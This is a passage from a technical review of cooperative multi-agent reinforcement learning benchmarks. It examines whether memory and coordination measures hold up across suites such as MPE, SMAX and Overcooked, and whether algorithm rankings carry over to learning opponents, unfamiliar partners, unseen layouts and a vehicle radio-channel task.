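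Higher returns could also come from a recurrent network simply being easier to train on some task. Tessera and colleagues therefore also required evidence that the agents' actions depend on their history. They measured this with

$$\text{history use} = \frac{I(H_t; A_t \mid O_t)}{\mathbb{H}(A_t \mid O_t)}.$$

The denominator is the entropy of the action $A_t$ given the current observation $O_t$, which measures how uncertain the action is once the observation is known. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty the agent's history $H_t$ removes. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left half the time, and nothing it currently sees indicates which way it will go. The score is 1 if its earlier observations always determine which way it turns, and 0 if they don't help predict the turn at all.

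Three further measures concern coordination:

- Private information flow is how much one agent's history and observation help to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history and observation already reveal.
- Action coupling is how strongly two agents' actions at the same moment go together, once both of their current observations are known.
- Directed information is how much one agent's past helps to predict what a teammate does next, beyond what the teammate's own past reveals.

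Estimates of these quantities from limited data tend to be above zero even when the true value is zero. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, recomputed the measures, and counted a property as present only if the value from the unshuffled data exceeded the shuffled average. For the coordination measures, this had to hold for only one agent in one of the training setups. Because these criteria are easy to meet, a finding that a property is absent is more convincing than a finding that it is present.

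| Tasks | Memory raises returns | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original StarCraft maps | 9 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 1 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
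| **All** | **16 of 37** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

Memory raised returns in 16 of the 37 tasks (43%). Five of the other 21 tasks are from the original Overcooked, where memory was unlikely to help because agents can see the full state. It is more surprising that recurrent policies had no reliable advantage in the 11 layouts of Overcooked V2, because its designers deliberately added hidden information.

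Hanabi is meant to test memory and inference, but the recurrent policies' lead there was only 0.28 points out of 25 and not significant. One reason may be that each observation in the 2025 experiments included the entire discard pile, so agents had less to remember.

The lack of an advantage doesn't prove that memory is useless, though. In one layout of the original Overcooked, recurrent policies scored 220 points lower than feed-forward ones. A recurrent network could match a feed-forward one without using its memory, so the lower score must come from the difficulty of training it. The same difficulty could hide a benefit of memory in Hanabi or Overcooked V2.

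The gains from memory on the StarCraft maps don't show that agents use it to work out what they can't see. Memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps, and two of the largest gains were on *2s3z* and *3s5z*, at 1.24 and 1.17 points on a scale where winning outright earns about 2. But on the original SMAC versions of these maps, open-loop policies, which received the step number as an input, did as well as normal ones. Both findings could hold if agents use memory to count steps, which a recurrent network can do and a feed-forward network can't. SMAX is also a different simulator, so its maps may be less predictable than SMAC's.

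The audit also casts some doubt on the redesign of the StarCraft benchmark. Private information flow appeared on two thirds of the original maps and two thirds of the SMACv2-style ones, so at least by this measure, the newer maps don't make agents depend more on what their teammates know.

### Is MPE a simple suite?

MPE was the only suite in which every task met all four criteria, which is unexpected because many researchers regard it as easy. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) left out MPE and SMAC because current algorithms already perform best on them, and concentrated on LBF and RWARE. Papoudakis and colleagues describe every MPE task except Speaker-Listener as fully observable, so agents would not need memory in those tasks. But Kontogiannis and colleagues call their MPE tasks partially observable and say that agents rely on their history.

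Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. The audit used Speaker-Listener, Spread and a third task called Simple Reference, in which two agents each observe the other's goal but not their own, and exchange messages while they move. Speaker-Listener and Simple Reference both hide the goal from the agent that needs it. The audit reports no results for Adversary or Tag.

Spread is the real test of the common view, and memory raised returns there too, by 2.5 points. This may be because the inputs that Papadopoulos and colleagues list for Spread include teammates' relative positions but not their velocities. An agent can't tell from a single observation which landmark a teammate is heading for, but it can from two in a row. So Spread isn't strictly fully observable, although an agent can easily recover the missing information with a little memory.

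Recurrent MAPPO also behaved differently across the three tasks. Directed information was highest in Speaker-Listener, where the goal can be communicated only through three symbols. History use and private information flow were highest in Spread, which has no useful messages. History use was lowest in Simple Reference, where agents can repeat the goal at every step through a channel of ten symbols. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the way an environment restricts information shapes coordination more than anything else.

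MPE can be easy and still be a valid test. An algorithm can score well on Spread with a little memory and score worse with none. But the history-use scores in the case study were only about 0.06 in Simple Reference and 0.10 in Speaker-Listener, so passing the criteria doesn't mean a task requires much reasoning about hidden information.

### How far to trust the measures

Tessera and colleagues stress that their measures describe what IPPO and MAPPO learned, not what the tasks require. A stronger algorithm might learn to use memory in Hanabi or do without it in Spread. They also warn that information estimates are noisy, especially with long histories or many actions, and advise against treating the criteria as strict pass/fail thresholds.

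The noise appears to be a bigger problem than that warning implies. A feed-forward policy acts only on the current observation, so the true value of its history use is zero. Yet for a four-legged robot in MABrax, the published estimate for IPPO is 0.46 with a feed-forward policy and 0.02 with a recurrent one.

Private information flow has a similar flaw. When agents act separately, an agent's own history and observation determine the probabilities of its actions, so a teammate's information can't help predict them. The true value should again be zero, but 26 tasks passed. In some environments a list of legal actions could carry extra information, but this wouldn't explain the results for MABrax, whose continuous controls need no such list. Shuffling the actions doesn't remove the error, because it also breaks the link between each action and the agent's own observation, and the error probably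 comes from that link.

Directed information doesn't have this flaw because it leaves out the teammate's current observation. The memory test is even more reliable because it starts by comparing returns. By that test alone, MPE isn't unique, since memory also helped on every SMAX map.

### Foraging and the warehouse

The audit didn't include LBF or RWARE, so it is an open question whether they require memory. The evidence on RWARE conflicts. Sable's returns fell in two RWARE tasks when its developers removed its memory of earlier steps. But the best performer on RWARE in the 2021 comparison, MAPPO with a shared network, had a feed-forward policy, which has no such memory. Neither study ran the audit's paired comparison.

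Returns in these environments can also hide differences in how agents coordinate. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) counted events such as failed attempts to load food. In a two-agent LBF task, MAPPO and IQL had nearly equal returns, 0.984 and 0.994, but IQL had 65% fewer failed loads. A low count of such events doesn't always mean good coordination, however. On the small warehouse map with four robots, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked one another but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while IPPO's robots blocked one another more often and made 2.7. MAPPO delivered 27 shelves on a similar task in 2021, so its training probably failed here, which makes this comparison less useful for ranking the two algorithms.

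Whether a task requires cooperation is separate from whether it requires memory. Cooperative LBF tasks are designed to require cooperation, but RWARE doesn't require it because a robot can make deliveries alone.

For some environments, researchers can prove whether a task requires cooperation. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) studied a grid world in which an agent can block a laser beam of its own colour so that a teammate can pass. They translated each layout into a logical formula and used a solver to check whether the team could win within a time limit without such help. If it could not, the layout requires cooperation. They then trained five algorithms and tested them on new layouts. All the agents reached their exits in up to 79% of attempts on layouts that could be won without cooperation, but in at most 0.4% on layouts that required it. On the latter,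 an average of 29% of individual agents still reached their exits and earned reward for it.

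## Do the rankings carry over to learning opponents, unseen layouts and applied tasks?

In this field, generalisation can mean either that an algorithm trains good teams on many different tasks, starting afresh on each one, or that a trained policy works on a task it was not trained on. The large comparisons of 2021 and 2025 measure only the first. For example, MAPPO's good results in the small warehouse come from robots that were trained in that same warehouse and not tested on another map.

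The two can come apart. Hidaoui and colleagues trained versions of Sable, a sequence model, on recorded data from several tasks and tested them on tasks left out of the training set. As they added RWARE tasks, returns on the training tasks fell while returns on the unseen tasks rose. They also derived a limit on how badly a policy can do on an unseen task:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \varepsilon + 2L\,d.$$

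The shortfall is the gap between the trained policy's return and the best possible return on the new task. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest shortfall on any training task, $d$ is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, and $L$ is an upper bound on how much any policy's return changes per unit of distance. The best policy for the new task loses at most $Ld$ in return when it is used on the nearest training task. The trained policy's return on that training task is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. Using the trained policy on the new task instead lowers its return by at most another $Ld$.

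With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $L = 1$ and $d = 0.2$, the shortfall could be as large as 0.45, even though the policy is nearly perfect on its training tasks. An ordinary benchmark score provides evidence only about $\varepsilon$. The limit assumes that returns change smoothly between tasks, which may not hold if, for example, one blocked corridor makes a whole route useless.

### Opponents that learn

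SMAC's enemy follows a script, so a team can win by exploiting the script's weaknesses. Researchers can instead make different algorithms play against each other, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls mixed-play. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt SMAC's battles this way. The two armies start in mirror-image positions, and both lose reward for a draw, which discourages them from avoiding a fight.

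The study compares IQL, COMA, VDN, QMIX, QPLEX, QTRAN, DOP and FOP, with five runs each. QTRAN is a value decomposition method with a looser constraint than QMIX's. DOP and FOP are actor-critic methods that borrow ideas from value decomposition. The study includes no PPO method.

In the paired mode, both armies learn at once for 10 million steps. DOP led for most of training in four of the seven scenarios and QMIX in two. DOP's lead was clearest in battles with large or mixed armies. On average, QMIX, VDN and QPLEX started behind DOP but had nearly caught up by the end. Li and colleagues describe the actor-critic methods as less stable because their win rates tended to fall during training, but a falling rate may only mean that the opponents were catching up. One side's win is the other's loss, so apart from draws, the eight average win rates can't all rise together.

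In the mixed mode, the enemy in each battle is picked at random from nine fixed opponents: eight trained models and the game's own AI. DOP averaged an 80% win rate over ten scenarios, and the value-based methods ended ahead of the other two actor-critic methods, COMA and FOP.

The ranking from scripted battles partly carried over. QMIX stayed near the top and COMA did worst in the paired mode, much as in the original SMAC experiments. Because the study didn't test PPO, it can't show whether MAPPO's lead over QMIX would also carry over.

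The number of units mattered more than the algorithm. When Li and colleagues gave COMA six Marines and its rivals five, every rival, including DOP, lost almost every battle. Teams of five can learn to beat six Marines controlled by the scripted AI, which suggests that those wins depend heavily on the AI's weaknesses.

Li and colleagues also tested trained policies on new opponents. Teams trained against a learning opponent usually beat teams trained only against the game's AI. Training against the mixed pool helped slightly less, and its benefit is harder to interpret because the pool may have contained opponents similar to those in the test.

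### A tournament that includes PPO

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new game in which two teams of five fight on small maps with obstacles. Each team has a Mage, a Warrior, a Hunter, a Rogue and a Priest, whose abilities depend on one another. For example, the Priest is the only healer but can't deal damage. Teams score points mostly by killing enemies, and a team wins when it has at least 20 points and more than its opponent.

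Six methods trained on 42 maps for about 250 million steps each. In 80% of training games, a team played its current self or an earlier copy. In the rest, it played a fixed MAPPO team or one of two scripts. The six trained teams and three scripts then played a tournament on five maps not used in training, with 200 games per pairing.

The results are Elo ratings, a scale from chess. In this tournament the average rating is 1,200, and an entrant with rating $R$ should beat an average one in a share

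$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R-1200)/400}}$$

of the games that don't end in a draw. Recurrent IPPO came first with 1,441, which corresponds to 80%. The table gives the final order and recurrent IPPO's average lead over each entrant in a separate set of games.

| Place | Entrant | Family | IPPO's lead, points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IPPO, recurrent | Independent learning | – |
| 2 | PQN-VDN, recurrent | Value decomposition | 3.2 |
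| 3 | MAPPO, recurrent | Centralised policy gradient | 0.6 |
| 4 | QMIX, recurrent | Value decomposition | 2.6 |
| 5 | IPPO, feed-forward | Independent learning | 2.9 |
| 6 | MAPPO, feed-forward | Centralised policy gradient | 7.0 |
| 7–9 | Three scripts | – | 7.6 to 8.0 |

PQN-VDN combines VDN's sum of agent values with a newer form of Q-learning that learns from many parallel games and needs no replay buffer. It came second even though it lost to recurrent IPPO by a wider margin than MAPPO or QMIX did, so a method's rank depends on which other methods are included. All four recurrent methods finished above both feed-forward ones, so memory predicted rank better than algorithm family did. The recurrent versions of IPPO and MAPPO performed almost equally, as they did on SMACv2.

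The order against scripts was quite different earlier in training. After 40 million steps, all six methods lost to the scripts. QMIX ranked first, losing by 1.7 points per game, and feed-forward IPPO ranked last, losing by 12.5. By the end of training, recurrent IPPO won 579 of its 600 games against the scripts. Both the opponents and the length of training had changed, so the reversal can't be attributed to the opponents alone.

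Hawili and colleagues entered each method in the tournament using a single training run, picked from a wider search. Their confidence intervals account for randomness in the games but not in training, so closely ranked methods could swap places with another run. Ranking first also only means doing better than the other methods entered. The game's lead developer, who controlled all five fighters and had no time limit, beat recurrent IPPO in all three of their games.

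Results on *Unreal-MAP* (2025), another platform for team battles, match the usual rankings less closely. In all the platform's tasks with several teams and scripted opponents, MAPPO did poorly, while other actor-critic methods beat the value-based ones. In its tasks with a sparse team reward, value-based methods generally did better than actor-critic ones, the opposite of the usual result in RWARE.

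### Unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot is a suite for testing how trained agents behave among unfamiliar agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the game and its map the substrate. Researchers train a population of agents on a substrate by any method. They then test some of these agents, the focal population, without further training, alongside a background population they have never encountered. Because the focal agents already know the substrate, a poor result points to trouble with the unfamiliar agents. The first version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 such test scenarios, which its developers created with the help of reinforcement learning.

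Melting Pot provides little evidence about the algorithm families compared here. Many of its scenarios involve trust, reciprocity or deception between agents whose interests differ. VDN, QMIX and COMA assume a single team reward, so they don't fit such scenarios unless researchers change the rewards. Melting Pot is more useful as a testing method that others can apply to cooperative teams.

Hawili and colleagues ran such a test by replacing one member of the recurrent IPPO team with the same class of fighter from another method. Of the 25 trained replacements, 24 made the team worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. Recurrent MAPPO's fighters fitted in best overall. PQN-VDN had come second in the tournament, but its fighters tied for the worst fit, so a method that trains strong teams doesn't necessarily train good partners.

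Distance between teammates explains much of the drop in team performance after a replacement. Healing and several other abilities reach only nearby teammates, and performance dropped more when the replacements stood farther away. PQN-VDN's fighters kept the tightest formation of all when teamed with each other, but they stayed much farther from IPPO's fighters, which hardly changed their positions in response.

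LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, reached the more favourable conclusion that ordinary IPPO copes with new partners. Using teams of observers and drones, they compared it with a version trained alongside partners from several algorithms. When each was paired with a partner trained by an unfamiliar Q-learning method, the version trained with varied partners scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scores varied so much that the test could easily have missed a real benefit.

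### Unseen layouts

Hidaoui and colleagues studied unseen tasks in LBF, RWARE, SMAX and Connector that differed from the training tasks in team size, map or other properties. Sequence models trained on one task did well on that task and poorly on others. Training on several tasks raised returns on unseen ones by a factor of 5.4 in RWARE and 1.3 in LBF. Recording more data from the same RWARE tasks raised returns on those tasks but had little effect on returns on new ones.

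Hidaoui and colleagues' three algorithms all use Sable's network and differ only in the training objective. The algorithms that learn values from the data generally did better on unseen tasks than the one that only imitates the data, but one value-learning algorithm got worse in LBF as the number of training tasks grew. Hidaoui and colleagues leave decentralised and CTDE methods to future work, so there is no comparable ranking of QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO on these tasks.

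More varied training also helped in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a study of warehouse robots that block each other's way. Adding a second layout to PPO's training raised its success rate from 34.3% to 57.9% with the same number of steps. The success rate of IMPALA, another actor-critic method, rose from 47.1% to 61.9%. The study used only one seed and tested no value-based method.

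The hardest unseen tasks are the eight endgames in MARL-BattleGrounds, which require an agent to plan its way out of a nearly lost position. Each has a known winning line of three to eight moves. The nine tournament entrants, including those that had done well on unfamiliar maps, won 23 of 18,432 attempts, and none did significantly better than random actions in any endgame.

### Sharing radio channels between vehicles

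*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic applied comparison. Vehicles on a simulated highway send short status messages to their neighbours. Each sender is an agent that picks one of four channels and one of four power levels, and senders on the same channel interfere with each other. The agents share a reward that combines data rates with a bonus for finished messages.

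Wang and colleagues built five tasks, each adding a difficulty to the one before. They compared eight algorithms with five seeds: VDN, QMIX, IA2C, MAA2C, IPPO, MAPPO and two forms of independent Q-learning. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches a strong reference that they computed by search. The table shows differences in average score, in percentage points. A positive number means the method named first scored higher.

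| What the task adds | Agents | Actor-critic against value-based | Value decomposition against independent Q-learning | Central against local critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single decision, vehicles in fixed positions | 4 | −1.8 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| 50 decisions in a row | 4 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Randomly varying signals | 4 | +1.5 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Randomly varying signals | 16 | +8.5 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
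| Many road layouts | 4 | +7.8 | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| Many road layouts | 16 | +36.3 | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| Local observations only | 4 | +6.8 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Local observations only | 16 | +28.5 | +3.0 | +4.0 |

On the simplest task, the value decomposition methods VDN and QMIX found the best joint action in 91% of runs, compared with 68% for independent Q-learning and about half for the actor-critic methods. Their scores were only slightly higher because the other solutions were nearly as good. Actor-critic methods moved slightly ahead once agents had to make a series of decisions, and PPO performed best when signals varied.

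The gap between the PPO and value-based methods widened sharply when one policy had to handle many layouts, meaning different vehicle positions on the road. With 16 agents, the value-based methods fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.33–0.38, while the PPO methods fell only from 0.95 to about 0.85.

This drop comes from the difficulty of learning one policy for so many layouts, not from meeting new ones. IPPO scored 0.85 on both training and held-out layouts, and independent Q-learning scored 0.35 on both. The held-out layouts came from the same generator as the 60,000 training layouts, much as SMACv2 draws its armies from one distribution. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the failures on Hidaoui and colleagues' tasks, which were deliberately different.

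The 36-point gap is hard to attribute to the algorithm family alone, because the two families were trained with different settings. In the tasks with many layouts, actor-critic methods trained for 10 million steps and value-based methods for 1.5 million, although computing times were similar. The actor-critic agents also shared one network, while each value-based agent had its own. With 16 agents, an actor-critic network therefore received over 100 times as much fresh experience as a value-based one. Longer training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the PPO methods passed the value-based methods' best scores early in training. Wang and colleagues didn't test the effect of sharing a network.

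In the last task, each agent sees only its own channels and message queue. Scores fell with four agents but rose for most methods with 16. To find out why, Wang and colleagues kept the input at full size but set everything outside an agent's own view to zero. This raised VDN's score from 0.35 to 0.60 and MAPPO's from 0.82 to 0.87, so the extra information had been lowering both scores.

Two of these results match those from the cooperative suites. The central critic helped only when agents had hidden information, as in Hanabi, and value-based methods did relatively worse as teams grew, as in Pressure Plate. PPO also did well in RWARE, but a single highway model is too little evidence that it will lead in other applications. Giving the value-based agents a shared network would be a simple way to test how much of PPO's lead here comes from the algorithm.
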